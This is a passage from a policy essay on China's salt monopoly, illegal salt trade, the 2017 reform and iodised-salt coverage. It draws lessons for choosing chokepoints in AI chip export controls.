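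Having few producers did less to keep the iodine dose consistent. Only about half of Madagascar's salt samples in 1998 had between 30 and 60 ppm of iodine, and samples from Antananarivo, the province around the capital, ranged from 7 to 210 ppm. The most consistent salt came from the home province of the largest company, the only producer with its own laboratory. A larger share of China's samples fell within its official range, but that range was wider.

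China and Madagascar had both concentrated production and clear responsibility for enforcement, while Indonesia had neither, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. That would require a country with few producers but unclear ministerial responsibilities, or one with thousands of producers and a capable regulator. Goh accepts that a decentralised system might work just as well if the government were committed to it. Madagascar achieved high coverage without a state monopoly, so a monopoly was not essential, but the comparison does not show whether China, with about 80 times the population and an established black market, could have done the same.

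Compliance also varied widely among China's provinces under the same monopoly. In 1999 only 28 percent of the salt in Tibet and 38 percent in Hainan, an island province in the south, was adequately iodised. Tibet had depended on salt from distant coastal producers until 1998, when the government improved compliance by setting up a factory near Lhasa. The share of Tibetan salt containing any real amount of iodine rose from 19 percent in 1997 to 52 percent in 1999.

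## Where did illegal salt come from, and why did it pay?

In interviews with Goh, managers at the national salt corporation and the provincial companies estimated that unauthorised salt made up about 10 percent of the Chinese market in 1998, and that more than half of it contained iodine. They could only guess at other people's illegal sales, but household surveys offer a rough check. Halfway between the 1997 and 1999 surveys, about 8 percent of households would have had salt without iodine. If the managers were right, illegal plain salt made up less than 5 percent of the market, so the remaining three points or more came from somewhere else, such as raw salt that people gathered for themselves. The surveys are compatible with the managers' estimate, but also with an illegal share of up to about 16 percent.

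Licensed factories supplied the illegal iodised salt. They added the iodine, which cost little, before smuggling the salt out. Chemical tests could not distinguish it from legal salt, so inspectors had to rely on transport permits and packet markings.

When a government enforces a rule through producers, leaks from licensed factories and rival sources of supply are different problems. A licensed salt factory had a known address, could lose its licence, and depended on the finance ministry for free iodine. An auditor could in principle have compared the iodine it used with the salt it declared, much as Ming officials had counted iron pans, though Goh does not mention anyone doing so. A family that scraped salt off a hillside had no licence and needed nothing from the state, and an audit of factories would not find it. Its salt also contained no iodine. Both kinds of illegal supply cost the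 treasury and the salt companies money, but rival sources usually harmed health as well.

### Overproduction by licensed factories

The state set prices as well as quotas. National rules issued in 2003 gave the central government control of factory and wholesale prices, left retail prices to the provinces and capped the retailer's mark-up at 20 percent. By 2014 the retail price was four times what the national corporation paid its approved producers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *2,000 years and 23 dynasties later, China to end state monopoly*. Since retailers could add at most 20 percent, the wholesale price must have been at least 3.3 times the factory price.

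Part of that difference paid for packaging, transport and an iodisation levy, but enough remained to make a private deal worthwhile. If the factory price were 100 and the wholesale price 333, a trader could pay the factory 150 and sell to a shop for 250. The factory would earn 50 percent more than on a legal sale, the shop would save a quarter, and the trader would have 100 left for costs and profit. Factories with hardly any money for repairs had good reason to accept.

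The temptation to make such a deal probably depended on who owned the factory. In Gansu and Liaoning, county governments owned the salt producers, so each tonne sold illegally cost the provincial company its margin and the county nothing. In Jiangsu, one conglomerate ran the whole industry, so illegal sales would have undercut its own legal ones. Guangxi's provincial company gave its producers 20 to 30 million yuan a year from its packaging and distribution profits, money they presumably did not want to risk losing. Goh describes these arrangements but does not compare how much salt was sold illegally under each.

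Producers have continued to supply unlicensed dealers since the 2017 reform. In December 2024 a trading company in Huainan, in Anhui province, bought 450 boxes of edible salt from a salt company in neighbouring Jiangsu without a wholesale certificate. Huainan's market regulator found 294 of the boxes in the buyer's warehouse the following April, and the case was against the buyer.

### Raw salt from hills, lakes and coasts

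Raw salt was the most common source of plain salt in Goh's account. People who lived near salt hills, dried-up lakes or the sea often refused to pay for salt they could collect themselves. In Xinjiang, officials found that families in the salt mountains did buy refined salt, but considered it a superior product and used it only for pickling vegetables and meat.

In 1999 about 99 percent of salt samples from the inland provinces of Hubei, Hunan and Henan contained iodine, compared with 79 percent in Fujian, 76 percent in Xinjiang, 72 percent in Qinghai and 60 percent in Hainan. The difference fits the idea that a chokepoint works only where people have no other supply, although poverty and distance also kept coverage down in some of the provinces with lower coverage.

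The police could do little about salt that nobody sold. In Fujian, Guangdong and Liaoning, where many residents made sea salt, the national corporation instead helped small licensed producers sell their raw salt to larger plants, which iodised it. This brought some of the rival supply back through the chokepoint. Elsewhere, health workers supplied iodine without salt. Sun and colleagues describe a 2007 survey of 101 high-risk counties, which found that 26 were still at high risk because raw salt was so easy to get. People in those 26 counties received capsules of iodised oil.

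Some coastal salt entered the market. In a district of Beihai, on the southern coast, *Iodine Deficiency and Excess Coexist in China and Induce Thyroid Dysfunction* found low coverage of iodised salt and attributed this to illegal private plants that sold coarse plain salt for less. *Iodized Salt Coverage and Influencing Factors in Chinese Out-of-Home Dining Venues*, a survey of 19,346 restaurants and canteens, found lower use of iodised salt on the coast than inland. It also cites a survey of Zhejiang province in which 34 percent of coastal households used adequately iodised salt, against 78 percent inland. Private salt farms are a likely cause, but closing them would not have changed the minds of restaurant operators who believed that seafood gave their customers enough iodine. Other operators never checked what they were buying.

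### Industrial salt sold as food

China makes far more salt for chemical works and other industries than for eating. China Daily (2009) reported that about 3,000 salt companies produced 68 million tonnes of crude salt a year, and eight million tonnes became edible salt. By 2023 output had reached 103 million tonnes, of which about 12.5 million was edible, according to an official note on draft salt-reserve rules.

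The exempt category was so much larger than the controlled one that even slight diversion mattered. If dealers had diverted 1 percent of the 60 million tonnes of non-edible salt in the 2009 figures, they would have had 600,000 tonnes, enough to supply 7.5 percent of the edible market. The exempt trade also had no chokepoint, because industrial salt could come from any of some 3,000 companies, while only a few were authorised to make edible salt.

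A gang in Chongqing, in the south-west, showed how little equipment the business needed. From 2007 it bought industrial salt, divided it into small packets and sold them to local wholesalers, who supplied shops in 15 districts and counties. The gang copied official packaging and regularly updated its copies. Police traced 788.85 tonnes of the salt before they arrested the gang's leader at his plant in November 2008.

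Goh found in the late 1990s that plain salt came less often from industrial salt than from raw salt. The police cases of the following years mostly involve industrial or feed salt, but that doesn't prove the pattern had changed, because police catch people who trade in salt, and families who gather their own rarely appear in court records.

### Feed salt in Guizhou

In Guizhou, a poor inland province where nearly every salt sample had contained iodine in 1999, salesmen sold salt meant for animal feed as food. The news site 浙江在线 (Zhejiang Online) reported in 2016 that they had been going round villages since 2014, telling people that the feed additive, sodium chloride, was refined salt that humans could eat too. It was white and cheap and tasted like table salt, so families used it for everyday cooking and to cure bacon and sausages. Laboratory tests found no iodine in it.

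According to Wang Hong, an official at the provincial salt bureau, Guizhou's farms and feed makers needed 5,000 tonnes of this salt a year, but more than 20,000 tonnes had entered the province since July 2014. Over two years they would have needed 10,000 tonnes, so at least 10,000 tonnes had no obvious farm use. One company, Shannong, set up 31 branches and bought 2,610 tonnes from a factory in Jiangxi province. Police found that it had sold 717.4 tonnes of this to households.

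Wang also estimated that nearly 20,000 tonnes of fake salt reached Guizhou's consumers each year, based on the gap between the roughly 140,000 tonnes the bureau sold in small packets and the more than 160,000 the province should have needed. Surplus feed salt would account for only about a quarter of that gap. The rest must have been industrial salt or something else, unless the bureau had overestimated how much salt people needed. Wang's claim that Shannong's sales affected two million people is also hard to interpret, because 717.4 tonnes shared among that many people comes to about 360 grams each, roughly a month's supply.

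The officials behind these figures had a motive to make the problem look serious. The State Council had just approved the 2017 reform, and Wang was warning that freeing the trade in industrial salt would flood the countryside with fake salt. Guizhou's salt inspectors acted on about 580 violations in 2014 and 1,210 in 2015, and the criminal cases they passed to the police rose from three to 70. Some of that increase may reflect inspectors looking harder, since the province set up a special investigation team in November 2015. But the tests and arrests in the Shannong case are not estimates, and a researcher at the provincial disease-control centre reported early signs that iodine deficiency was returning.

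Two sets of rules also conflicted over feed salt. Under the salt regulations of the 1990s, livestock salt belonged to the monopoly and had to contain iodine. A 2011 regulation on animal feed put sodium chloride for feed under the agriculture ministry. Chinese officials normally apply the newer of two conflicting rules, but the State Council had revised the salt monopoly rules in 2013, so each side could argue that its rule was newer. While they disagreed, feed salt became exempt from the salt laws in practice.

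### Different prices in neighbouring provinces

Each province had one retail price for iodised salt, but prices differed between provinces. Goh found a price of 85 fen (hundredths of a yuan) in Shandong and 120 in neighbouring Jiangsu, without stating the weight, so people had a reason to carry salt from Shandong into Jiangsu. Goh lists this trade as a source of plain salt, but people had the same reason to move legal iodised salt, which did not harm Jiangsu's consumers.

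Goh suggested that the national corporation compare prices in neighbouring provinces and remove the differences. The 2003 pricing rules required officials to consider neighbouring provinces' prices when setting their own. But the rules also generally kept a single retail price for each province, so prices could still jump at provincial borders.

### The smuggler's sum

The price gap is the difference between what a good costs where it is legal or cheap and what it fetches where it is restricted or dear. A smuggler's expected gain depends on three other quantities as well:

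expected gain = price gap − carrying cost − (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

A smuggler who is caught loses the money the salt would have fetched, plus any fine. For a load taken from Shandong to Jiangsu, the price gap is 120 − 85 = 35. Assuming transport costs a tenth of the selling price, or 12, the smuggler makes 23 on a load that gets through. If inspectors only seize the load, the smuggler loses the 120 it would have sold for, so smuggling is profitable as long as they catch fewer than 19 percent of loads. If they also impose a fine of five times the selling price, the loss is 720 and the break-even chance of being caught falls to 3 percent.

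The same assumptions give very different results for Guizhou, where the salt bureau put the price of edible salt at about 4,000 yuan a tonne, feed salt at 800 to 1,200 and poor-quality industrial salt at about 300.

| Trade | Buying price | Selling price | Left after carrying cost | Break-even chance, seizure only | Break-even chance, seizure and fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong salt sold in Jiangsu (fen) | 85 | 120 | 23 | 19% | 3% |
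| Feed salt sold as food in Guizhou (yuan per tonne) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 65% | 11% |
| Industrial salt sold as food in Guizhou (yuan per tonne) | 300 | 4,000 | 3,300 | 83% | 14% |

The Guizhou results are upper limits, because villagers bought feed salt for its low price, so the dealers must have charged less than 4,000 yuan. Two officials told 浙江在线 that profits on fake salt could reach 20 times the outlay, close to the profits on drugs. That is more than the bureau's own prices imply, since even industrial salt would sell for only about 13 times what it cost. But the ranking in the table would still hold at lower selling prices. Passing off an exempt product as food salt could stay profitable under several times as much policing as carrying salt between provinces.

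A fine of five times the value is realistic. Shenzhen's penalty rules made it the maximum for unlicensed producers of large quantities. Under the national rules of 2017, it is the minimum for large-scale unlicensed producers and wholesalers, and the maximum is ten times, as Chongqing's penalty scale sets out. Smugglers in Shenzhen also risked losing their vehicles. Inspectors could hold a vehicle for up to 45 days, and rules revised in 2005 let the city dispose of it if the owner did not accept the penalty. For a small load, the lorry might be worth far more than the salt. Informants received 100 yuan for each tonne of illegal salt they reported, with a minimum of 500 yuan, so even a few sacks were worth reporting.

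How often inspectors caught smugglers is the least certain part of the calculation. Inspectors in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, caught some illegal dealers within two months. If those dealers moved one load a week, inspectors caught roughly one load in nine, or 11 percent. At that rate, selling salt from Shandong would still be profitable if a caught dealer lost only the load, but a fivefold fine would make it unprofitable.

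Smugglers' odds of being caught seem to have been much lower in Huantai, a county in Shandong. In 2011 the county's salt office sold 10,148 tonnes and seized 2.25 tonnes of illegal salt, according to the Huantai county yearbook. If illegal salt had been 10 percent of the local market, as in the national estimate for 1998, inspectors would have seized about 0.2 percent of it. If it had been only 1 percent, they would have seized about 2 percent. The average fine was about 330 yuan a case. Either smuggling paid in Huantai or there was hardly any, which is quite possible because legal salt had been cheap in Shandong.

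Large dealers also risked prison. A Chongqing court sentenced the gang's two leaders to 13 and 12 years and fined them 400,000 and 150,000 yuan. At Guizhou's prices, the price gap on 788.85 tonnes of industrial salt would have been about 2.9 million yuan. The gang earned less than that because it sold to wholesalers, but the fines might still have been smaller than its profit. For a dealer on that scale, prison was probably a greater loss than the fine.

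In August 2015 a trader in Duyun, in southern Guizhou, exposed a supply of illegal salt by phoning the local salt bureau to ask whether he could sell some low-sodium salt that another dealer had offered him. Inspectors found nearly ten tonnes of salt without iodine, in packets whose hidden security marks did not match the bureau's. While the police were questioning the trader, the dealer rang to ask for his money. The police traced the supply to two men with an automatic packing machine, seven rolls of counterfeit bags and a forged business licence from a state salt company. The trader cooperated because, unlike most people who buy contraband, he had not known the salt was illegal.

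### Why salt companies hunted smugglers

The provincial salt companies had a lot of money at stake in this enforcement. If Guizhou's 4,000 yuan a tonne was the retail price and the fourfold mark-up reported by The Christian Science Monitor applied there, the factory would have received about 1,000 yuan and the shop at most 667. That would have left the wholesaler at least 2,333 yuan a tonne for packing, transport and profit, or about 47 million yuan a year on the 20,000 tonnes that the Guizhou bureau thought it was losing. Recovering even a small part of that could pay for many inspectors.

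Fines, by contrast, were hardly worth collecting for the money. In 2011, Huantai's salt office made a profit of 615,600 yuan and imposed fines of 13,860 yuan, about 2 percent as much. The office sold the salt, licensed 1,050 retailers and pursued the dealers who undercut it.

This gave the state a police force that needed little encouragement, whereas a chip seller who turns away a doubtful customer loses a sale. But the companies' interests only partly matched the public's. They lost as much money on a smuggled bag of iodised salt as on a smuggled bag of plain salt, although only the plain salt threatened health. If more than half of the illegal salt in 1998 contained iodine, a patrol that seized whatever it found would have spent much of its effort on salt that was safe to eat. The companies also had no commercial reason to check whether their own packets contained enough iodine, and the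 health bureaus did this instead.

### The case against the salt police

Viard, an economist, argued in 2014 that the state spent this money solely to protect the monopolist's inflated profits, and that it would do better to spend it on making salt safe. Critics quoted by The Christian Science Monitor blamed the monopoly for the crime it was fighting, since traders had a reason to pass off industrial salt as table salt only because the government set the retail price so high. Sun Jin, a competition-law professor at Wuhan University, said the profits went to "a small group of top officials". China's competition authorities also investigated salt companies in Wuchang for making customers buy other products along with salt, which the Kluwer Competition Law Blog cites as a sign of official dissatisfaction with the system.

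Many of the people caught were harmless. In 2014 a couple named Huang moved their restaurant from Zhengzhou to Xinzheng, about eight miles away, and took their salt with them. Inspectors in Xinzheng seized the salt and fined them 35 dollars, then apologised after the story reached national television. Both towns are in Henan, where a single retail price applied, so the Huangs could not have profited from moving the salt. The rule they broke protected each local wholesaler's territory from other wholesalers.

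In February 2013 the salt bureau in Hangzhou, where the shopping site Taobao is based, had the site remove all edible salt, including iodised salt and imports from Europe and Japan. China Trade News (2013) reported that quite a few of the sellers ran physical shops and held retail salt licences. A bureau official said the problem was the sales channel, because Zhejiang had recently tightened its rules on transport permits. The official also said the ban was meant to stop people making and selling illegal salt, but a licensed grocer who posts iodised salt to another city is not a health risk.

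These cases show that the police protected territories and profits, but Viard's word "solely" overstates this. Viard's article does not mention iodine, and the salt in the Chongqing and Guizhou cases had none. The critics have a stronger case on price. If Guizhou had cut the price of edible salt from 4,000 to 1,500 yuan a tonne, then on the table's assumptions the break-even chance for feed salt, with seizure and a fine, would have fallen from 11 to 4 percent, and a modest amount of policing might have ended the trade. For industrial salt at 300 yuan, it would have fallen only from 14 to 12 percent. Dealers would have made less on each tonne, but selling industrial salt as food would still have been profitable, so Guizhou would have needed inspectors even without the monopoly's mark-up.

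## What changed when China freed salt prices and sales in 2017?

China kept its monopoly on edible salt after the 2017 reform. Article 2 of the rules that the State Council revised in December 2017 keeps edible salt under monopoly management. The government repealed its March 1990 salt regulation at the same time, as the State Council (2018) announced, but the revised monopoly rules replaced it. Many accounts still describe the reform as the end of the monopoly, including the headline of Ma (2016), *China's govt announces end to 2,000 year-old salt monopoly*, and a report on the State Council's own English website (State Council, 2016).

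The reform let licensed firms compete under their own brands. Provincial wholesalers can trade anywhere in the country, and smaller ones anywhere in their own province. A designated producer that applies for a wholesale certificate must receive one, and nobody may stop a wholesaler from selling inside its permitted area.

Outsiders could invest only by joining an existing salt company. Wang Qiang, an official at the planning agency in charge of the reform, told 浙江在线 (2017) that the numbers of producers and wholesalers could fall but not rise. If the government had opened the trade all at once, he said, new firms would have rushed in faster than regulators could supervise them. Chen Guowei, a former head of the government's salt office, disagreed because he thought salt was no harder to keep safe than other foods. He wanted the state to continue the reform until it had abolished the monopoly.

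A Chinese official interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementing Reduced-Sodium Salts as a Population-Level Intervention* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2021) recalled a more dramatic change, in which private companies entered the market after 2017 and the state companies lost control of it. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on new producers, unless the official meant private investors in existing firms or competitors from other provinces. The official also said that before the reform, a provincial company that wanted people to eat low-sodium salt could make more of it and display it prominently in supermarkets. After the reform, the government could still decide who sold salt but had less control over which kinds they sold, and the market share of low-sodium salt fell sharply.

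### Who inspects the salt now

Before the reform, the bureau that policed a province's salt and the company that sold it were one organisation, which Chen describes as having two signboards and a single staff. The central government told all 31 provincial-level governments to separate the two by the end of 2017. Chongqing's government abolished its salt bureau, put its economic commission in charge of the industry and gave food-safety inspection to the food and drug regulator. Market regulators later took over that work nationwide.

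Wang Qiang put the number of salt inspectors at nearly 20,000 in early 2017, so the figure of 25,000 "at one point" seems plausible. Transferring them was slow because they held company posts rather than public ones, and many counties had not yet set up the food regulator that was supposed to receive them. The government therefore allowed a transition period until the end of 2018.

The new inspectors do not lose money when somebody undercuts the local salt company, so they have less reason to seize a restaurant's legal salt just because it came from the next town. They also have less reason to hunt smugglers, and salt is only one of many foods they must check. Xinhua's *China revises regulation to reform salt industry* (2018) reported that the reform also ended compulsory production plans and transport permits, two of the old inspectors' tools. An inspector who stops a lorry can no longer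 use a missing permit to prove an offence.

In their place, the government relies mostly on records, which producers and wholesalers must keep for at least two years. Planners also promised a national tracing system that would let shoppers scan a packet to see who made it. A shop that buys from an unlicensed source can have the salt confiscated and be fined up to three times its value. If a firm loses its licence, the managers responsible are barred from the salt trade for five years. In 2017 more than twenty agencies, including the central bank and the supreme court, signed a memorandum on joint sanctions against serious offenders in the industry.

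Records help only if someone checks them, and Guizhou's market regulator found several problems when it made unannounced visits in 2019. Wholesalers were reselling salt against the rules, shops had incomplete purchase documents, and packets were labelled with iodine levels that did not match the province's standard. Some local offices were not carrying out their new duties. The regulator then ordered a list of every outside wholesaler selling in the province and closer checks on food factories that bought directly from them, in case industrial salt came in that way.

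### Spare capacity and prices

According to Wang Qiang, China could make more than 50 million tonnes of edible salt a year and ate about 10 million. Before 2017, a factory could use its idle equipment only by breaking its quota. Since then, it has been able to sell the surplus openly to licensed wholesalers, or to shops if it holds a wholesale certificate. Licensed traders can also move salt from provinces where it is cheap to provinces where it is expensive. The reform therefore legalised some over-quota sales and some trade between provinces, which reduced leakage without changing what people ate. Similarly, if a government raised the performance limit below which AI chips need no licence, it would record less smuggling even if the same chips reached the same buyers.

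Some of the old trade remains illegal. The Jiangsu company that supplied an unlicensed trader in Huainan in 2024 could have legally sold the same salt to a firm with a certificate.

Wang Qiang expected spare capacity to keep ordinary salt cheap, and at first it did. A supermarket salt price index published by Xinhua's information service and the national salt corporation fell from 1,000 in January 2018 to 982 that December, then rose to 1,389 by December 2025. Part of the rise may come from expensive varieties, whose prices Wang had expected to rise further above those of plain salt. The closed list of producers may also have weakened competition, although the index cannot show this.

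Over the same eight years, the companion index for industrial salt, which covers salt that soda and chlorine plants buy, fell from 1,000 to 917. Edible salt became about 50 percent more expensive relative to industrial salt, though the monthly figures fluctuate and the increase was only 34 percent in November 2025. If ordinary edible salt followed the index, dealers who pass off industrial salt as edible salt can now make more per tonne than they could in 2018. Critics of the monopoly had blamed high official prices for this fraud, but freeing prices does not seem to have narrowed the gap between edible and industrial salt prices.

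### Lawful plain salt and smuggled salt

Under State Administration for Market Regulation rules that took effect in March 2020, firms can sell non-iodised salt if the label prominently says "not iodised", so finding it in a shop no longer proves an offence. The rules also ban selling industrial salt as food and ban all loose salt in shops and restaurants.

An inspector can now learn much less from a chemical test. Of two packets without iodine, one may be a licensed firm's lawful product and the other industrial salt in a counterfeit bag, so the inspector has to read the label and trace the maker to tell them apart. The ban on loose salt helps, because loose salt has no label to check. A household survey usually records only the iodine content of the salt in the jar, so it cannot separate people who chose salt without iodine from people whom a dealer cheated.

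### How much illegal salt is there?

There is little evidence of how large the illegal salt trade has been since 2017. There seems to be no national estimate to compare with the salt managers' guess of 10 percent in 1998, and no published national total of seizures. Single cases such as the one in Huainan prove that the trade continues but don't show its size. Guizhou's visits in 2019 found poor paperwork, which could hide illegal salt or merely reflect careless shopkeepers.

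When news of the reform plans broke in 2014, Chinese social media users worried that fake salt would fill the shops, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The household surveys allow a rough check on that fear. In 2022, about 4.4 percent of households had salt without iodine. Some of them had bought it lawfully or gathered their own, so smuggled plain salt must have reached fewer than 4.4 percent of the households in the survey's scope. This limit does not cover smuggled salt that contains iodine, but that kind does little harm to health.

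Inland figures are also evidence against a flood of uniodised salt. *A Cross-Sectional Study of Iodine Nutritional Status Among School-Age Children in Chongqing* reports on salt tested in 2023 from the homes of 7,751 children in the city, where the gang of 2007–08 had sold its industrial salt. Iodine was present in 99 percent of the samples. In Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, *2021—2024年广西壮族自治区南宁市碘缺乏病监测数据分析* reports that 97.3 percent of 15,941 samples were adequately iodised.

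The share of adequately iodised salt did fall sharply in one inland city, Zhongwei in Ningxia. Health workers there tested salt each year from about 900 homes of schoolchildren and pregnant women. The share fell from 90.3 percent in 2016 to 67.9 percent in 2017, then rose to 78.7 percent in 2018, 91.6 percent in 2019 and 94.4 percent in 2020, according to *Analysis of monitoring results of iodine deficiency disorders in Zhongwei City* (2021). In 2018 the city's shops stocked 13 kinds of salt, and 11 of 130 samples had no iodine. The drop came in the first year of free sales and ended soon after the transition, which suggests that local control lapsed while the inspectors were changing over. It is not clear from the tests whether the salt without iodine was illegal.

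### What the iodine surveys found

In China's national surveys, the share of households with adequately iodised salt fell slightly and then levelled off. It was 95.3 percent in 2011, according to *Temporal Trends in Incidence of Nutritional Deficiency among Older Adults in China*. It was 90.2 percent in both 2018 and 2019 and 91.2 percent in 2022. *Iodized Salt Coverage and Influencing Factors in Chinese Out-of-Home Dining Venues* cites the 2022 figure and adds a national sample of restaurants and canteens. From 2021 to 2024, its researchers took 50 grams of cooking salt from each of 19,346 venues, chosen at random in stages across all 31 provinces and only from townships with little iodine in the water.

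| Survey | Iodised salt | Adequately iodised salt |
|---|---|---|
| Households, national, 2019 | 95.9% | 90.2% |
| Households, national, 2022 | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Eating places, national, 2021–24 | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Eating places, inland | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| Eating places, coastal | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| Children's homes, Chongqing, 2023 | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Children's homes, Zhejiang, 2022 | 64.7% | 58.1% |

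The national figures are still just above China's thresholds for eliminating iodine deficiency, which are 95 percent for coverage and 90 percent for adequately iodised salt, but use of adequately iodised salt is much lower in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province south of Shanghai. *A Comparative Study on the Dietary Iodine Intake and the Contribution Rates* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys of 9,798 Zhejiang residents in 2010 and 5,890 in 2022. The share of households with adequately iodised salt fell from 76.65 to 64.20 percent. The surveys did not follow the same families, since each used a new sample, from 22 counties in 2010 and 16 in 2022. With twelve years between them, they also do not show when the share fell.

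Plain salt replaced iodised salt in many households. In 2010, three-quarters of households had salt with at least 22.93 milligrams of iodine per kilogram. By 2022, at least a quarter had salt with none. In the coastal districts the median was 0.42 milligrams per kilogram, so at least half of the households there were using plain salt.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Iodine Nutritional Status and Its Associated Factors Among Children and Adolescents*, tested salt from the homes of 688 young people in Zhejiang in 2022. Some 65 percent of the samples contained iodine, and about 90 percent of those were within the official range, which gives the 58.1 percent in the table. Of the 42 percent of homes without adequately iodised salt, about five in six had plain salt, and the rest had iodised salt with the wrong dose. In the mid-1990s the main problem had been the dose. The sample is small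 because the researchers dropped almost two-thirds of the 1,983 participants, whose data were incomplete.

The two Zhejiang studies reached different results on how much the change matters for health. He and colleagues asked people what they had eaten over three days and estimated that 34.8 percent consumed less iodine than the average person needs, up from 15.1 percent in 2010. On the coast the share was 54.8 percent. But Jiang and colleagues measured iodine in urine and found a median of 160 micrograms per litre among coastal children, within the healthy range of 100 to 200. Children whose families used plain salt had a median of 161.6. The studies covered different ages, and He and colleagues weighed the salt people used at home, which may miss the iodised salt in restaurant meals. Urine is the more direct measure, but 15 percent of the children were below 100, and the study did not include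 pregnant women, for whom iodine deficiency does the most damage.

### Why coverage fell

Coverage began to fall before the reform. *Time Series and Spatial Epidemiological Analysis of the Prevalence of Iodine Deficiency* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) analysed national monitoring up to 2018 and found a decline that began after 2012 and a steep drop in 2016 and 2017. Firms could not sell freely until January 2017, so the reform cannot explain all of that drop. Some of it may come from a new survey method. Until 2015, health workers sampled 15 households in each of 20 villages in a typical county. From 2016 they worked through primary schools. The 2017 round also covered only 2,321 counties, about 500 fewer than the year before. Fan and colleagues predicted that coverage would keep falling until 2022, but the 2022 survey found it almost unchanged from 2019.

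The government lowered the amount of iodine in salt in 2012, after years of worry that people were getting too much. Until then, adequately iodised salt had to contain between 20 and 50 milligrams per kilogram. Afterwards the range was 18 to 33 in Zhejiang and 13 other provinces, and 21 to 39 in most of the rest. Factories can miss a range about half as wide more easily, so the share of adequately iodised salt could fall even if they worked as carefully as before. People who still bought iodised salt also took in less iodine under the new standard. But the new standard cannot explain why more households had salt with no iodine, because salt counts as iodised in the surveys if it has at least 5 milligrams per kilogram.

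Some people had turned away from iodised salt long before 2017. People in China had been arguing for about a decade over whether it causes thyroid disease when Xu, Chen and colleagues (2014) published *The Association of Thyroid Nodule with Non-Iodized Salt among Chinese Children*. In 2026 a dietitian was still telling Science and Technology Daily that rumours linking iodised salt to thyroid nodules and cancer had no scientific basis. Fan and colleagues suggest that the success of iodisation also contributed, because few people now see serious iodine deficiency and the public has become less aware of it.

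The reform made it easier to act on such doubts. Papers by Fan and colleagues and by He and colleagues both link it to a wider choice of salt and to plain salt entering ordinary shops. World Finance's *China set to grind down its salt monopoly in market shake-up* describes a government requirement to supply iodised salt to 90 percent of the market, which left the other 10 percent open to plain salt.

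The places where plain salt is most common point more to legal choice than to smuggling. Illegal salt used to sell because it was cheap, and in the 1990s the regions with low iodised salt coverage were often poor and remote. In the survey of eating places, the odds that a kitchen used iodised salt were more than three times as high in low-income areas as in high-income areas, after allowing for geography and type of kitchen. Tibet and Xinjiang, which had some of the lowest coverage in 1999, had good coverage by 2018, while coverage fell in Shanghai, Tianjin and Zhejiang. People in rich cities had less reason to risk fake salt to save a few yuan, and more access to seafood and new brands. This doesn't prove that people chose plain salt legally, because illegal sea-salt plants have also operated on the coast and no survey recorded whether the plain salt it found was lawfully labelled. But legal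 choice probably accounts for much of the decline on the coast. In Ningxia and Gansu, which are neither coastal nor naturally high in iodine, Fan and colleagues think looser management is the likelier cause.

Lawful plain salt can also reach people who need iodised salt. In scattered villages across parts of eight provinces, including Hebei, Shandong and Henan, the drinking water contains too much iodine, so the government supplies plain salt there. Fan and colleagues found that iodised salt coverage also fell in the surrounding areas, where families need it, and attribute this to plain salt from the high-iodine villages. This can happen without forgery or bribery, since a shop can sell the wrong kind to a customer from the next village.

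In 2026, fourteen government agencies adopted a plan that requires iodised salt in iodine-deficient areas and a guaranteed supply of plain salt where the water is high in iodine, with a revised iodine standard by 2027 (杨 and 史, 2026, *14部门发布方案 分区精准防控碘缺乏病*). The 1994 rule was easier to enforce because it was almost the same everywhere. The new plan suits people's needs better, but officials will have to know which village a packet of salt is in to tell whether it is in the right place.

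## Which companies could serve as the chokepoint for AI chips?

Like officials enforcing China's new iodine plan, those enforcing chip controls need to know both what a chip can do and who will use it. No layer of the chip industry is a good place to check both, because the layers with the fewest suppliers are the furthest from the final user.

| Layer | Main suppliers in 2026 | Governments with direct authority | What the supplier can see |
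|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for extreme-ultraviolet machines | Netherlands | Which factory has each machine |
| Foundries | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Taiwan, South Korea, China | The full chip design and who ordered it |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States | The first buyer, sometimes a distributor |
| Chip design | Nvidia, which takes about half of all high-bandwidth memory, then Google, AMD and others | United States | The first buyer, often a server builder |
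| Server assembly | A dozen or more, including Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro | Taiwan, United States, China | The delivery address |

The foundry shares come from Counterpoint Research and are for the third quarter of 2026. They cover all kinds of chips, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chips. The memory shares are for the second quarter and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Nvidia's share of about half is an assumption in a model by Epoch AI, a research group, which puts it at 52 percent in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027. Nvidia's share may well fall, since TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) finds that Google's demand for HBM is growing fastest.

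### What each supplier knows

ASML's engineers install and service its machines, so the company knows where they are, but it doesn't know whose chips a factory prints with them. Control over these machines can stop a country from building its own advanced foundry, but it can't determine which customers an existing foundry serves.

Foundries also need machines to etch, coat and inspect silicon. Many of these are American, and some have been exported to China illegally. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about 252 million dollars for such exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency (BIS, 2026). Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 shipments, worth about 126 million dollars, to SMIC, China's largest foundry.

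TSMC receives the complete layout of every chip it makes. It can count the transistors and compare the layout with earlier designs, but it can't track the chip after delivery. It could turn away a suspicious customer without losing much revenue, because another buyer would take the slot. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that orders for AI chips have filled TSMC's most advanced lines. Customers would be harder to replace on its older lines, which can still make restricted chips.

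High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Phones and cars rarely need it, so a large order is a sign that someone is making AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses eight stacks. A government that knew how many stacks the three manufacturers had sold could estimate how many AI chips should exist, much as Ming officials estimated a group's salt output from its iron pans.

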